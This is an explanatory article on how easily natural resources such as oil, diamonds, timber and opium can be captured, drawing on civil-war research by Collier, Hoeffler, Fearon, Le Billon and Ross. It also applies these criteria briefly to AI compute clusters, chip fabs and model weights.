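# Concentration, lootability and obstructability: scoring how easily a resource can be captured, from oil and diamonds to compute clusters, chip fabs and model weights

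## What capturing a resource means and where the criteria came from

Resource capture means taking control of the income from a natural resource by theft, armed force or political power. Economists and political scientists began comparing how easily resources could be captured in the late 1990s, to explain why some countries rich in oil, gems or timber fell into civil war while others stayed at peace. Part of the answer was whether production is concentrated in one place or spread across the countryside, how much skill and equipment it takes, and how exposed the goods are on their way to market. The same physical traits can also help in assessing the computing equipment and software behind artificial intelligence (AI), which may also bring large incomes to whoever controls them.

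### Rent and capture

Economists use the word "rent" for income from a resource above what is needed to keep it in production. If a barrel of oil sells for $70, and $25 covers wages, upkeep and a return good enough to keep the operator in business, the other $45 is rent. For a field producing 100,000 barrels a day, that comes to $4.5 million a day, or about $1.6 billion a year. The operator would keep pumping for $25 a barrel, so someone else can take the $45 without stopping production. Normally a government takes much of it through royalties, taxes or a state oil company. A militia captures the field when it seizes the wells and makes the operator pay it the rent instead, while the same workers keep pumping the oil.

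Most businesses are poor targets for extortion. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2000), the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler give the example of shopkeepers who pay protection money to a gang. The gang cannot demand much, because the shopkeepers would move away if it did. Mines, land and trees, by contrast, cannot move. Their owners have already sunk money into them and will keep producing after a predator has taken most of the surplus.

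How easily a resource can be captured (its capturability) depends on who is trying to capture it, and researchers took some time to make this clear.

### From one category of exports to three criteria

Collier and Hoeffler (1998), in *On Economic Causes of Civil War*, had already listed the amount of natural resources among four strong determinants of whether a country has a civil war and how long the war lasts. They measured this amount by the share of national income that comes from exporting primary commodities, which are goods sold raw or lightly processed. Collier (1999), in *Doing Well out of War*, explained why he used these exports as a stand-in for "lootable" wealth. Manufacturing depends on delicate networks of information and transactions that a predator would wreck, whereas a plantation or mine does not, and it often earns enough from a lucky natural endowment to survive heavy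 extortion. Its produce travels a long way to port, and armed men can stop it anywhere along the route. Raw produce also carries no brand, so foreign buyers have trouble telling that it came from rebels. Collier wrote that "these factors apply equally to rebel organisations as to governments", but later researchers came to doubt that they apply equally.

Collier and Hoeffler put this reasoning into a small model. Let y be a country's income, n the share of income that comes from primary commodity exports, r the size of the rebel force and g the size of the government's army. The rebels' takings are then

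R = (ny)^α × r / (r + g), with α below 1.

The term (ny)^α is the available tribute, which grows with commodity exports but at a slowing rate. The fraction r / (r + g) represents how well the rebels do against the army. The rebels must pay their fighters a wage that rises with the country's income, and they must field a minimum number relative to the army, or the army will turn from guarding exports to hunting them. Rebellion begins when the tribute that a force of this minimum size can take covers its wages. Commodity exports also fund the army. Where exports are small, a slight increase makes rebellion easier to finance, but where they are already very large, the army they fund outgrows the tribute and the model predicts less war.

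The published version, *Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004), tested the idea on civil wars that broke out between 1960 and 1999. With other conditions at their average, the estimated risk that a war would start within five years was about 22 percent where primary commodity exports made up a third of national income, and 1 percent where a country exported none. Collier's 1999 estimate of the effect was much smaller, with a country that drew a quarter of its income from these exports facing four times the risk of a country that had none. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, later found that the 2004 result weakens under small changes to the data, but it shaped the debate.

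Collier and Hoeffler's model measures primary commodity exports with a single number, n, which doesn't show how easy a resource is to seize. A dollar of coffee from thousands of scattered farms counts the same as a dollar of oil from one offshore platform. *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* (Fearon 2005) points out that the measure covers all foodstuffs, tobacco, rubber, wood, fuels and metals such as copper and tin, but leaves out diamonds and illegal drugs. Yet Collier and Hoeffler had introduced their theory with diamonds in Angola and Sierra Leone and drugs in Colombia. Fearon thought they were probably right that better funding makes rebellion more likely, but that commodity exports were a bad measure of such funding. When Collier and Hoeffler split the category into food, other farm goods, oil, other raw materials and a mixed group, the only division that made a significant difference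 was oil against everything else.

Other researchers therefore divided the category by physical type. In *Natural resources and civil conflict*, a review of this work, Rigterink (2010) describes the new question as whether a resource is extracted at one point or in many dispersed places. Miners dig some diamonds from deep deposits at a single site and sift others from riverbeds over a wide area, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds to attract the same people.

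Three scholars did much of this sorting. Philippe Le Billon, a geographer at the University of British Columbia, started from the observation that many armed groups of the 1990s had turned to oil, timber and gems to replace money from Cold War sponsors. In *The Political Ecology of War*, Le Billon (2001) sought to explain the role of resources in war by their material form and geography, and he matched types of resource to types of conflict. Michael Ross, a political scientist, compared how particular resources had fed particular wars and defined more exactly what makes a resource easy to loot or its transport easy to block. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) concluded that only petroleum and alluvial diamonds, the riverbed kind, are consistently associated with bad political outcomes. Päivi Lujala and her colleagues studied where deposits lie in relation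 to the fighting. According to *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives*, Lujala found that oil inside a conflict zone tends to raise the number of battle deaths, while oil elsewhere in the same country tends to lower it.

Their work, and that of others around them, yields three criteria:

- Concentration is the degree to which production happens in a small area that a single group can control (a point-source resource) instead of over a wide area that no single group can easily hold (a diffuse resource).
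- Lootability is the ease with which individuals or small teams of unskilled workers can extract a resource and transport it.
- Obstructability is the ease with which a few lightly armed people can block a resource's transport.

### Five would-be captors

Writers on "resource wars" often have different captors in mind. Le Billon (2007), in *Geographies of War*, separates a geopolitical tradition, concerned with tension between states over "strategic" supplies, from a political-economy tradition, concerned with looting and resource dependence. Writers in both traditions discuss oil, and whether they count it as easy or hard to take depends on which captor they mean.

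Crude oil is a poor target for thieves. At $70 a barrel it sells for about fifty cents a kilogram, and it has to be stored in a tank, moved by vehicle and eventually refined. People do tap pipelines, sometimes on a large scale, but they can't move the oil field itself.

Rebels face a similar difficulty. Fearon argues that large profits from oil require control of a national production or distribution system, which rebels lack. They can extort money by threatening the flow, which is known as holdup. They can also sell a foreign company or government the right to oil they do not yet hold, a trade Ross called "booty futures". Fearon notes that of thirteen civil wars in which Ross thought resources were most likely to have mattered, only one, in the Congo Republic in 1997, showed evidence that a sale of oil futures helped pay for the start of a rebellion. A separatist movement is better placed,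 since it wants the territory as well as the money and could run the wells as a government if it won.

Coup leaders can capture oil revenue without going near the wells. The oil company already pays into an account that the state controls, and whoever commands the presidential palace, the finance ministry and the army controls that account. The obstacle for coup leaders is the loyalty of soldiers and officials. Crude is heavy and drilling takes skill, but neither protects the revenue from a coup. Fearon's own explanation of why oil producers have more civil wars is partly similar. He argues that oil makes control of the state, or of the region with the oil, a tempting prize. Rigterink likewise distinguishes the role of resources as revenue during a war from their role in making control of the government more valuable.

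A sitting government can capture a resource most easily. Collier and Hoeffler observe that governments usually levy their taxes at the port, the tightest choke point on the route, while rebels must seize shipments elsewhere. Even when a government is lawfully entitled to the money, the term "capture" applies if rulers use their position to take income from its owners or from the public, for instance by seizing a private company's field or diverting oil revenue to their own supporters. Ross notes that governments can conceal oil revenue by understating the value of fuel they sell cheaply at home.

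The physical type of a resource matters here too, but its effect can be the opposite of what the civil war literature would suggest. Deposits that are hard for rebels to exploit may help dictators stay in power. Ross reports research by Jørgen Andersen and Silje Aslaksen in which oil and kimberlite diamonds, which companies dig from hard rock, lengthened authoritarian rulers' time in office, while alluvial diamonds and some other minerals could shorten it.

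A foreign state brings an army, engineers and perhaps its own refineries. An oil field's compactness helps such a captor because a modern force can occupy and guard it. Iraq overran Kuwait within days in 1990 but lost it the following year, when a coalition drove its army out. Le Billon's *The Geography of “Resource Wars”* describes the attempted annexation of Kuwait, separatism in Indonesia and Nigeria, civil war in Angola and coups in Iran and Venezuela as conflicts in which resources played an important part. Most of these places have oil, but the captors are quite different.

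### Clusters, fabs and weights

Producing AI depends on a few assets that somebody might also try to capture. A compute cluster is a large set of AI chips at one site, networked to train models or run them for customers. It fills one or more large buildings and draws at least as much electricity as a town. A chip fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips by building up circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, some of which use machines that very few companies know how to make. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, stored as a file. Producing them may occupy a cluster for months, but they are only data. Unlike oil, they can be stolen by copying, which leaves the owner with the original.

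The definition of rent applies fairly well to compute clusters. Most of a cluster's cost is paid before it opens, and after that electricity and staff take up a modest part of what a busy cluster can earn. A captor could take the rest and the machines would keep running, as Collier and Hoeffler described for mines. But chips become outdated within years, while a large oil field can produce for decades, so the captor's advantage fades sooner.

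People ask whether AI wealth resembles resource wealth mostly because rents change how a government relates to its citizens. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in 1987 to states where the rents go directly to the government and only a few people help generate them, while the majority share in or spend them. As Ross describes it, both men argued that a government with this income does not have to tax its citizens and is therefore less accountable to them. Citizens whose work pays for the state can bargain with it by striking, evading taxes, voting or leaving, but they have less leverage when the money comes from oil.

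Even if an oil state can do without its people's taxes, it still needs them as soldiers, clerks, teachers and nurses. If AI systems came to do a large share of paid work, a government or company that controlled them might need much less human labor as well. How much less depends on how far automation goes and on who ends up with the income.

The evidence from oil supports part of this. Ross finds that no country with high oil and gas income that was authoritarian in 1960, or at independence if that came later, had successfully become democratic by 2006. He also cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found a negative effect of oil on democracy, which held up across methods. But he says scholars have reached no consensus on the mechanism. Rigterink points out that the tax argument assumes a government stops collecting taxes once it has enough revenue, while economists usually assume that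 governments want all the revenue they can get.

Two differences weaken the comparison. Beblawi's rents reach the state directly, whereas income from AI goes first to private companies, and a government that wanted to live on it would have to tax those companies heavily or take them over. The countries also differ. The strong finding is about autocracies staying autocratic. For democracies, Ross describes conflicting results. Some studies find that oil steadies them, some find no effect, and others find that it can help to break them, mainly in poorer countries. Many of the leading AI companies and the most advanced fabs are in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and the oil record is least informative about rich democracies like these.

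## Concentration and distance from the capital

The location of a small production area affects how much it helps a captor. The army can easily guard an oil field near the capital, but the same field in a province that wants independence may give local rebels a reason to break away. In the 2001 article, Le Billon crossed concentration with distance to get a "tentative typology" that matches four kinds of resource to four kinds of conflict.

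### The two distinctions

Oil fields, deep mines and other point sources usually use expensive equipment and few workers. Producing diffuse resources, such as riverbed gems, timber, crops and fish, involves many people using cheaper tools.

A concentrated resource takes fewer soldiers to guard than a dispersed one. Suppose an army puts a post every 200 metres around a site and needs five soldiers per post to cover all shifts. A mine one kilometre square has a four-kilometre edge and takes 100 soldiers. A square gold field of 400 square kilometres has an 80-kilometre edge and takes 2,000, who still would not be watching the diggers inside. Le Billon (2003), in *Matières premières, violences et conflits armés*, describes riverbed diamond zones covering hundreds of square kilometres as hard for any army to secure.

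Distance can be geographical or political. A proximate resource lies close to the centre of power. A distant one lies in remote territory along a porous border, or among people whom the government excludes or who oppose it. A mine two hours' drive from the capital could count as distant if the people around it reject the government. Päivi Lujala instead measures how far deposits lie from the fighting.

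Crossing the two distinctions gives this table, with a few of Le Billon's cases in each cell:

| | Point-source | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximate** | Violent state control, including coups: Algeria (gas), Congo-Brazzaville (oil), Iraq and Kuwait (oil) | Rebellion or rioting: El Salvador (coffee), Chiapas in Mexico (cropland), Senegal and Mauritania (cropland) |
| **Distant** | Secession: Biafra in Nigeria (oil), Bougainville in Papua New Guinea (copper), Western Sahara (phosphate) | Warlordism: Angola (diamonds), Cambodia (gems, timber), Liberia (timber, diamonds) |

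Le Billon argued that armed groups adapt to the resources within reach, which makes some kinds of conflict more likely than others but does not limit an oil country to coups and secessions. He also wrote that the presence of a resource does not by itself predict conflict.

### What each captor has to hold

To capture a resource that is concentrated and close to the capital, a group has to hold the government. Oil companies deal only with a recognised government, so the group needs the capital and enough foreign recognition to keep the companies paying. A fairly small force may be able to take the capital if most of the army stays in its barracks, because it then has to fight only the presidential guard and whichever other units remain loyal.

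The fighting in Congo-Brazzaville in 1997 largely followed this pattern. Offshore oil made up 85 percent of the country's export earnings, and the war centred on the capital, sparing the oil installations at Pointe-Noire on the coast. Le Billon notes that President Pascal Lissouba, who had the oil revenue, should have won quickly, but he lost after five months. Much of the army stayed out of the war, and other soldiers backed his rival, the former president Denis Sassou Nguesso, whom the dominant French oil company allegedly also favoured. Angola then sent troops to support Sassou Nguesso. The typology fits the location of the fighting, but the outcome depended on the loyalty of soldiers and on a foreign army. Militiamen on all sides also looted the city for themselves, which some called "taking a share in Nkossa", after an offshore oil field.

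Iraq's attempt to annex Kuwait is in the same cell, although in that case a foreign state invaded a whole country. The table doesn't distinguish between invasions and palace coups, even though they require very different forces.

When a concentrated resource is far from the capital, local people may have no realistic chance of taking power there, and they can't sell oil or copper without legal title to it. Secession would give them that title, but they have to hold a whole region against the national army, with broad support from its population, before the resource earns them any money. Le Billon therefore treats the resource mainly as a promise of future income and a tool for recruiting. In Aceh, Indonesia, the separatist movement formed in the 1970s as companies began to exploit large gas reserves. In its 1976 declaration of independence, the movement complained that $15 billion a year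 went to "Javanese neo-colonialists". But Aceh had been an independent sultanate until the Dutch conquered it in the nineteenth century, and most secession movements have similar roots unrelated to resources.

Bougainville fits the prediction of secession but is a weak example of capture. The Panguna copper and gold mine had for years supplied nearly half of Papua New Guinea's export earnings. In November 1988 consultants rejected a claim for pollution damage, and a local landowner, Francis Ona, walked out of the meeting. Within days he and other landowners blew up electric poles at the mine with explosives stolen from the company. They demanded $11 billion in compensation, independence and the closure of the mine. The mine soon shut, and in the war that followed, after government repression and a blockade, possibly more than 10,000 people died. A few militants could stop the mine, but neither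 they nor the government could then collect its income. The grievance seems to have been about damage and exclusion at least as much as revenue. Berman (2014) finds that secessionist insurgencies are more likely in mining areas, which agrees with the table, but such a correlation can't show whether people rebel because they are angry at a mine or because they want to own it.

Farmland near a centre of power is hard to capture because its value depends on the labour of thousands of people. An armed group can force people to work for a short time by taking hostages, but it can't supervise scattered farmers for years. It needs their cooperation, so rebellions over land tend to be mass movements against landowners and the officials who enforce their titles. Colombia's FARC guerrillas protected peasants on their holdings and guaranteed them minimum prices for coca and other crops. Le Billon compares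 such groups to a mafia more than to a welfare state, but they still have to leave farmers enough to keep farming.

The government or its allies can also capture such a resource. The violence between Senegalese and Mauritanian communities in 1989 grew partly out of a European-funded irrigation project on the lower Senegal River. As the land became more valuable, Mauritanian notables used manipulated land titles to push out people labelled "Senegalese", which required a land registry and police but no guerrilla army.

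The prediction for diffuse resources far from the capital is warlordism. A captor needs to hold only some of the producing land, the tracks out of it and a border crossing. A few hundred fighters can do that against an army spread over the whole country, without having to win the war. Charles Taylor tried to seize Monrovia, Liberia's capital, in the war he began in 1989. After regional troops stopped him, he ruled much of the countryside and took control of its timber and rubber, as well as the port of Buchanan, which exported iron ore. Le Billon describes lootable resources as a fallback for rebels who have failed to take the state.

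Dispersed income is also hard for a rebel leader to control. A leader can hand out money from a foreign sponsor to keep commanders in line, but local units collect the money from logging or gem digging and may keep it. A commander of the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communist guerrillas, told Le Billon in 2001 that the problem with financing the movement by trade was keeping it together, because everyone likes doing business. The leadership supported the families of soldiers at the front and strictly controlled trade and border crossings, but many units defected anyway. The government side also profited from the trade. It let Thai companies cut timber in Khmer Rouge territory if they paid taxes and bribes, while the guerrillas taxed the same companies. So a diffuse resource can support a rebellion for years without any one group controlling it.

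Angola's civil war had both patterns. The government got its income from offshore oil fields that the rebel movement UNITA could not attack, while UNITA sold diamonds from fields too spread out for the government to shut down. Each side held the resource that suited its kind of force, and the war lasted decades.

### Congolese gold and Casamance marijuana

In Le Billon's 2001 table, gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo appears under both secession and warlordism, so the category can't depend on the substance alone. The two entries may refer to different deposits. Gold occurs in hard rock, where a company digs a mine, and as grains in river gravel, where anyone with a pan can find some. Diamonds also occur in both kinds of deposit. The 2003 article gives riverbed gold near a border as an example of a resource that a small movement can hold for years, as Laurent Kabila's did in the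 east of the country before he became president.

The deposit doesn't fully determine how concentrated mining is either, because the same ground can be mined in different ways. As many as 350,000 people in the country work in artisanal mining, according to Inkstick's *Rebels with a Business Cause Part II*. Artisanal miners work independently of large mining companies, which also leaves them exposed to armed groups. Le Billon writes that from the 1970s, volatile or falling prices and a lack of maintenance drove large mining companies in poor countries out of business, and smaller operators took over the most accessible reserves. A gold site that a few hundred employees had worked behind a fence became one where thousands of diggers worked for themselves.

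War can also make mining more diffuse. Investors rarely hurry to rebuild a multimillion-dollar mine destroyed by fighting, while small traders and diggers will accept the risk. Diffuse mining may therefore sometimes be a consequence of warlordism, and a researcher who classifies a resource from wartime conditions will find a link between the two that is partly reverse causation.

The marijuana of Casamance, a region of southern Senegal with a long-running separatist movement, is more troubling. The 2001 table lists it as a point-source resource, in the secession cell. But many farmers can grow cannabis on scattered plots with hand tools, and Le Billon's own definition counts farm products as diffuse resources. The likeliest reason for the entry is that Casamance had a secession war and the crop was classified to match. If even a few cases were sorted by their outcome, the match between resources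 and conflicts is weaker evidence. The revised table in Le Billon's 2005 chapter covers only legally traded goods, so it omits Casamance and keeps Congolese gold only under warlordism.

Distance raises a similar doubt. Algeria's gas comes mostly from the Sahara, hundreds of kilometres from Algiers, yet it counts as proximate. Le Billon explains that oil is usually far from the capital but that the state guards it closely. He also lists cropland in Chiapas as proximate, although Chiapas borders Guatemala and its indigenous communities had long complained of neglect, which is close to his definition of distant. He does speak of rioting in "a provincial or national capital", but if provincial capitals count, nearly all farmland is proximate. The definition is loose enough that a researcher could classify many resources as either proximate or distant. If "proximate" means "firmly under government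 control", the claim that rebels rarely capture proximate resources is nearly true by definition.

Le Billon later separated some of the factors that the word "diffuse" had combined. *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives* lists a resource's physical properties, how it is produced, and its location and spread as separate influences on how easily rebels can profit from it. In a fair test, people who did not know what happened later would classify each site by these traits as they were before any fighting.

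### When the state is the captor

Development economists also distinguish point-source from diffuse resources, but they do so to explain why some resource exporters are badly governed and grow slowly, whether or not they have a war. *The Varieties of Resource Experience* (Isham and colleagues, 2005) grouped countries by their main type of export and compared the quality of their governments. Countries that relied on point-source exports, which in the paper include oil, minerals and plantation crops, did relatively poorly on a range of indicators, even after allowing for other likely causes. Countries that exported livestock and food from small family farms did not show the same strong effect. Isham and colleagues argue that a narrow source of income deepens social and economic divisions and weakens institutions, so countries cope badly when prices fall, as many did in the 1980s.

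In this argument, the resource lies where the government, or a small group close to it, can collect the income by signing contracts, without using force. DiJohn (2002), in *Mineral Resource Abundance and Violent Political Conflict*, traces the economic reasoning to the geographer Richard Auty, who held that products needing a lot of capital tend to have few owners. Oil is the typical case. Sugar also qualifies, although cane covers a great deal of land, because it has to be processed immediately after harvest and only a large plantation can afford the mill. Rice and maize need much less money to start, so the income from them spreads through the population.

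A government that relies on this income may also become easier to attack. DiJohn sets out the reasoning of the political economist Mick Moore, who builds on the rentier-state argument about taxes and counts foreign aid along with mineral income. A state that collects few taxes keeps few officials in the countryside and knows little about what happens there, so it may be vulnerable to guerrillas and private armies. Its mineral or aid income also lets it buy weapons without asking much of its people. If Moore is right, income from an oil field that is safe from rebels can weaken the state's hold on the rest of the country, including any riverbed diamonds.

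DiJohn doubts that mineral wealth makes violence more likely. Moore assumes that rulers already own the resource and mean to plunder it. But a ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time has good reason to grow the economy, since there will then be more to collect. Conflict also depends on whether people see the division of the income as legitimate and whether the discontented can organise. DiJohn also notes that of 22 countries that suffered humanitarian emergencies between 1992 and 1994, only seven relied mainly on mineral exports.

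The objections about rulers' motives are stronger than the count. Seven out of 22 is just under a third, which has to be compared with the share of all poor countries that exported minerals. If that share was also a third, minerals made no difference, but if it was a fifth, mineral exporters had more than their share of emergencies. DiJohn treats minerals as point-source resources and concludes that looting should matter little for them, although Le Billon classes riverbed diamonds, which are also minerals, as diffuse. The count covers emergencies, so it does not bear directly on Isham and colleagues' finding about government quality, but DiJohn's warning about cause and effect does apply to that finding. Minerals were a very small part of Angola's exports when war broke out there in the 1960s, and war and poor policy helped to make the country depend on them. Badly governed countries may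 export mostly oil and minerals because other industries have failed.

### Concentrated sites and concentrated ownership

Auty's sugar plantation shows that a resource can have few owners even when it is produced over a large area. Geographic concentration refers to how much ground a captor must hold, and ownership concentration to how many people or companies decide where the income goes. Both are usually high for oil, which is probably why writers on the resource curse seldom separate them.

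A resource can be produced in many places while control of its trade or revenue is concentrated. Diamond mines and diggings are scattered across many countries, but for much of the twentieth century a cartel dominated by the South African company De Beers controlled most of the trade in rough stones. A militia could take a diamond field without affecting the cartel's power over prices. Cocoa in Côte d'Ivoire grows on a great many farms, but a state fund that stabilised its price gave the government a hold on the income that farmers produced. Whoever captured the state also gained control of the fund, without having to seize any farms. Le Billon describes the cocoa rents and the fund as important instruments in the struggle for regional power. This kind of state control may help to explain why Isham and colleagues found that countries exporting coffee and cocoa also scored poorly on governance,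 though small farmers grow much of both crops.

Thousands of artisanal miners may dig in one valley, each selling a few grams of gold. An armed group can surround the valley and take a share of every sale, but a tax office would struggle to keep accounts on thousands of people without fixed employers.

Geographic concentration matters more for rebels, because they take income at particular places and a company with fifty sites has to defend each one. A government can reach all fifty through the company's head office by taxing the company, appointing its directors or nationalising it, so the distance between sites hardly matters if they are all within its borders. A large owner can also resist the government. De Beers's control of the diamond trade gave it influence over mining towns and regional politics, and in Congo-Brazzaville both contenders had access to oil money during the war. A government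 dealing with thousands of small producers faces no rival of that size, but it has to collect from each one separately.

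## Lootability

Lootability is how easily unskilled individuals or small teams can extract and transport a resource. It matters because a group that holds a deposit earns nothing from it until it gets the material out of the ground and to a buyer. The definition comes from Ross's 2003 chapter on civil wars, *Oil, Drugs, and Diamonds*. He classed drugs, alluvial gems, farm crops and timber as relatively lootable, and deep-shaft minerals, oil and natural gas as relatively unlootable. Of the chapter's seven hypotheses, five concern lootability, one concerns obstructability, and one concerns whether the resource is legal to sell.

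Lootability and concentration are separate traits, but lootable resources are often scattered, and some writers treat being lootable and being scattered as the same thing. The political scientist David Wiens (2013), for example, classes oil, gas, copper and kimberlite diamonds as "point-source (nonlootable)" and alluvial diamonds and timber as "diffuse (lootable)". The two classifications mostly match, but concentration determines how many soldiers it takes to hold a resource, while lootability determines whether those soldiers can earn anything from it. A dealer's vault of rough diamonds is extremely concentrated but still lootable, because one thief could carry off the contents.

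### Extraction and transport

Ross's definition joins two conditions that don't always go together:

| | Easy to transport | Hard to transport |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to extract** | Alluvial diamonds, riverbed gold, opium | Timber, coffee, bananas |
| **Hard to extract** | Kimberlite diamonds, deep-shaft gold | Crude oil, natural gas, copper ore |

Resources differ greatly in how easily they can be transported. To sell $100,000 worth of crude oil at fifty cents a kilogram, a rebel unit would have to move 200 tonnes, which takes a convoy of tankers. The same value of coffee at $3 a kilogram would weigh 33 tonnes and fill a couple of large trucks. Rough diamonds at $100 a carat would weigh 200 grams.

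Resources differ just as much in how hard they are to extract. The political scientist Richard Snyder (2004), in *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?*, points out that an alluvial diamond miner usually needs only a pick, a shovel and a sieve. He defines lootable wealth as valuable goods with low economic barriers to entry, which puts more weight on extraction. A kimberlite diamond is as easy to hide as a riverbed one, but producing it requires a large mine. Rebels can steal the stones already in the mine's safe, but they will probably struggle to keep the mine producing.

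A few men with chainsaws can fell timber, but to sell it they need trucks, a passable road and a buyer who accepts bulky cargo. That is why the Khmer Rouge taxed Thai logging companies instead of hauling the logs themselves. A group that does this depends on outsiders, who can withdraw their trucks, and on a road that the enemy can find.

In *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration* (2019), Conrad, Greene and colleagues distinguish rebels who smuggle a resource from those who extort money from its producers. They argue that smuggling in particular gives rebels the flexibility and mobility to withstand government repression. Extortion ties a group to the place where producers work. If they are right, ease of transport affects a rebel army's survival as well as its income, because fighters who have to retreat can keep smuggling elsewhere. This is a reason to keep ease of transport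 separate from the other conditions for lootability.

### Local income and separatism

Ross expected lootable resources to benefit local people and the poor more than unlootable ones do, because extracting them takes little training and employs people who already live nearby, while a gas field's few jobs usually go to engineers from elsewhere.

Evidence from the Afghan opium trade supports this. *Stimulant or depressant* (2023) compares Afghan districts whose soil and climate suit opium with districts where it grows poorly, as international drug prices rise and fall. Higher prices raised household living standards and reduced conflict in the suitable districts. Economists would call this an opportunity cost effect, since people who earn more from farming give up more by joining a militia. The opposing contest effect is that a more valuable crop gives armed groups more to fight over. The study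 cites work by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, who found that the more labour a resource takes to produce, the less likely a price rise is to set off violence.

Easy extraction doesn't guarantee that the workers keep the money. Snyder describes poor miners in Sierra Leone handing their diamonds to Lebanese dealers in exchange for food, equipment and credit. Anyone could dig, but few people had the foreign contacts to sell the diamonds or the capital to feed diggers through weeks without a find. Much of the profit went to the dealers.

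Ross's hypothesis about separatism follows from the same reasoning. Where a resource is unlootable, local people get little of the wealth unless they win their own state. Where it is lootable, they already earn from it and can keep selling it without a recognised state. Aceh's gas and Bougainville's copper fit this account well. Burma (Myanmar) is an exception, because some 25 ethnic armies formed in its remote borderlands and many of them paid for their wars with opium. Casamance, with its marijuana, is another, though in both places the quarrel with the central government had causes besides the crop. The hypothesis is better read as a claim that unlootable wealth adds a grievance in regions that already see themselves as separate.

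### Who receives the income

Ross uses simple arithmetic to reason about which army gains from a resource. When rebels overrun a resource worth R to the government that holds it, the government loses R. If the resource is unlootable, the rebels can't work it and gain nothing, so the balance between the two sides shifts by R. If it is lootable, the rebels also gain R, so the balance shifts by 2R.

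Suppose a government has $100 million a year for its army, $20 million of it from a mine, and the rebels have $40 million. The government is $60 million ahead. If the rebels overrun the mine and it is unlootable, the government loses the $20 million and its lead falls to $40 million. If the mine is lootable, the rebels also gain the $20 million, and the lead falls to $20 million. Rebels therefore have more reason to fight for a lootable mine, and the government has more reason to defend it.

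The 2R figure assumes that the resource was earning the government its full value, R. That is doubtful for lootable resources, because the features that let rebels sell diamonds quietly also let ordinary smugglers do it. According to Snyder, Sierra Leone's official diamond exports in 1988 came to $22,000, while Lebanese syndicates were exporting an estimated $250 million a year. When rebels seized the diamond fields three years later, the government was earning almost nothing from them. The shift in resources between the two sides was therefore closer to R than to 2R, and nearly all of it was the rebels' gain. Ross's figure for unlootable resources is also too simple where rebels can collect money by threatening a pipeline, so the government's loss and the rebels' gain both need to be estimated case by case.

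Ross examined 15 conflicts from 1994 to 2001 in which natural resources had played a part, to see who received the income. Lootable resources figured in ten of them, and in all ten the income went to the rebels alone or to both sides. Unlootable resources figured in eight, and the income went to the government alone in four and to both sides in the other four. The two groups overlap because at least three conflicts had both kinds of resource. Angola, where the government had offshore oil and UNITA had diamonds, is the clearest example.

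The pattern is strong for so few cases. Four of the 18 cases left the income with the government alone, and all four involved unlootable resources. If lootability made no difference, all four would fall among the eight unlootable cases by chance about 2 percent of the time (70 of 3,060 arrangements).

Comparing these cases with random placement overstates the evidence, because some wars supply two of the cases and Ross chose wars in which resources mattered. An oil field can matter to a war even if the government keeps every dollar, because separatists want it. Riverbed diamonds usually attract notice as a cause of war when rebels are selling them. A government that held its lootable resources securely would probably have had no war to list, or a war in which nobody thought the diamonds important. So the score of ten out of ten partly reflects how Ross chose the wars. The fifteen wars also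 come from a single eight-year period soon after the Cold War, when many rebel groups had just lost their foreign sponsors. The cases show that rebels who are already fighting can usually get at lootable wealth, but not how often lootable wealth leads to war.

### Discipline and duration

Ross also expected lootable resources to weaken discipline in whichever army controls them. This happened on the rebel side when Khmer Rouge units went into business for themselves, and it can happen in government armies too. During Sierra Leone's war, civilians called some government troops "sobels", soldiers by day and rebels by night, because they looted the districts they had orders to defend.

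Lootability reduces how much capturing a resource shifts the balance of power. An army that takes $20 million from a gem field gains less than $20 million worth of fighting power if its officers pocket half the money and its soldiers leave to mine.

A rebel movement can avoid some of this by taxing a trade centrally instead of letting each unit run its own, as the Taliban did with opium in Afghanistan. Research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago found that in years when the Taliban collected a lot of opium tax, its attacks looked more like a conventional army's direct assaults and less like sporadic guerrilla raids. This lootable crop paid for a more organised force, perhaps because the movement collected the tax centrally and left the growing to farmers.

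Ross's last hypothesis about lootability is that it prolongs non-separatist wars, in which rebels want to control the central government. Looting gives the weaker side money to keep fighting when it would otherwise have given up. Poor discipline makes the fighting harder to end, since a leader who can't control his commanders can't promise that they will observe a ceasefire. Some commanders may also want the war to continue. Snyder cites accounts of enemy forces in Angola, Liberia, Cambodia and Bosnia cooperating to plunder while officially at war.

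In a 2004 article on the length of civil wars, Fearon found that conflicts last longer when rebels get major funding from contraband such as opium, diamonds or coca. He argues that settlements are hard to reach because a weak government that grants a region autonomy could take it back after the government has regained strength and the rebels have disarmed. Rebels who foresee this keep fighting. Income earned during the war makes settlement even harder, because the rebels can hold out more easily and need a better offer to make disarming worth the risk.

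Long wars could also lead to looting. A group that has fought for fifteen years has had time to build a smuggling network and has probably needed one. Le Billon sees lootable resources as a fallback for rebels who have failed to take the capital, which implies that some wars were already long when rebels turned to gems. A study of war duration would need data on when the trade began, as well as whether it existed.

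### Contraband

Ross added legality as a third criterion, after lootability and obstructability. He expected an illegal resource to favour rebels unless the government is willing to endure international sanctions. A recognised government could lose loans, aid, trade and diplomatic standing if foreigners catch it selling heroin. Rebels have none of these, and the courts already treat them as criminals. So even when both sides could physically run an illegal trade, in practice it is open mainly to rebels. Snyder says that no country can have a "Ministry of Cocaine". In the 1980s, Manuel Noriega's government in Panama and Luis García Meza's in Bolivia tried to set up public monopolies over illegal drugs, and the United States stopped them both.

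US policy has largely followed this line of thought. Brookings (2016) describes a conventional view, dominant in the US government, that armed groups profit heavily from illegal trades and spend the money on military strength, which weakens the government by comparison. This view applies Ross's argument about shifts in relative strength to drugs. *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War* (Ross, 2006) found that the number of rebel groups selling contraband rose sharply between the early 1970s and the late 1990s.

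Governments can change the legal status of a resource, unlike the depth of a mine. The Kimberley Process, an international scheme that began in 2003, requires rough diamonds to travel with a government certificate. Diamonds stayed just as lootable, but the scheme made stones from rebel-held riverbeds harder to sell legally without affecting identical stones dug under government control.

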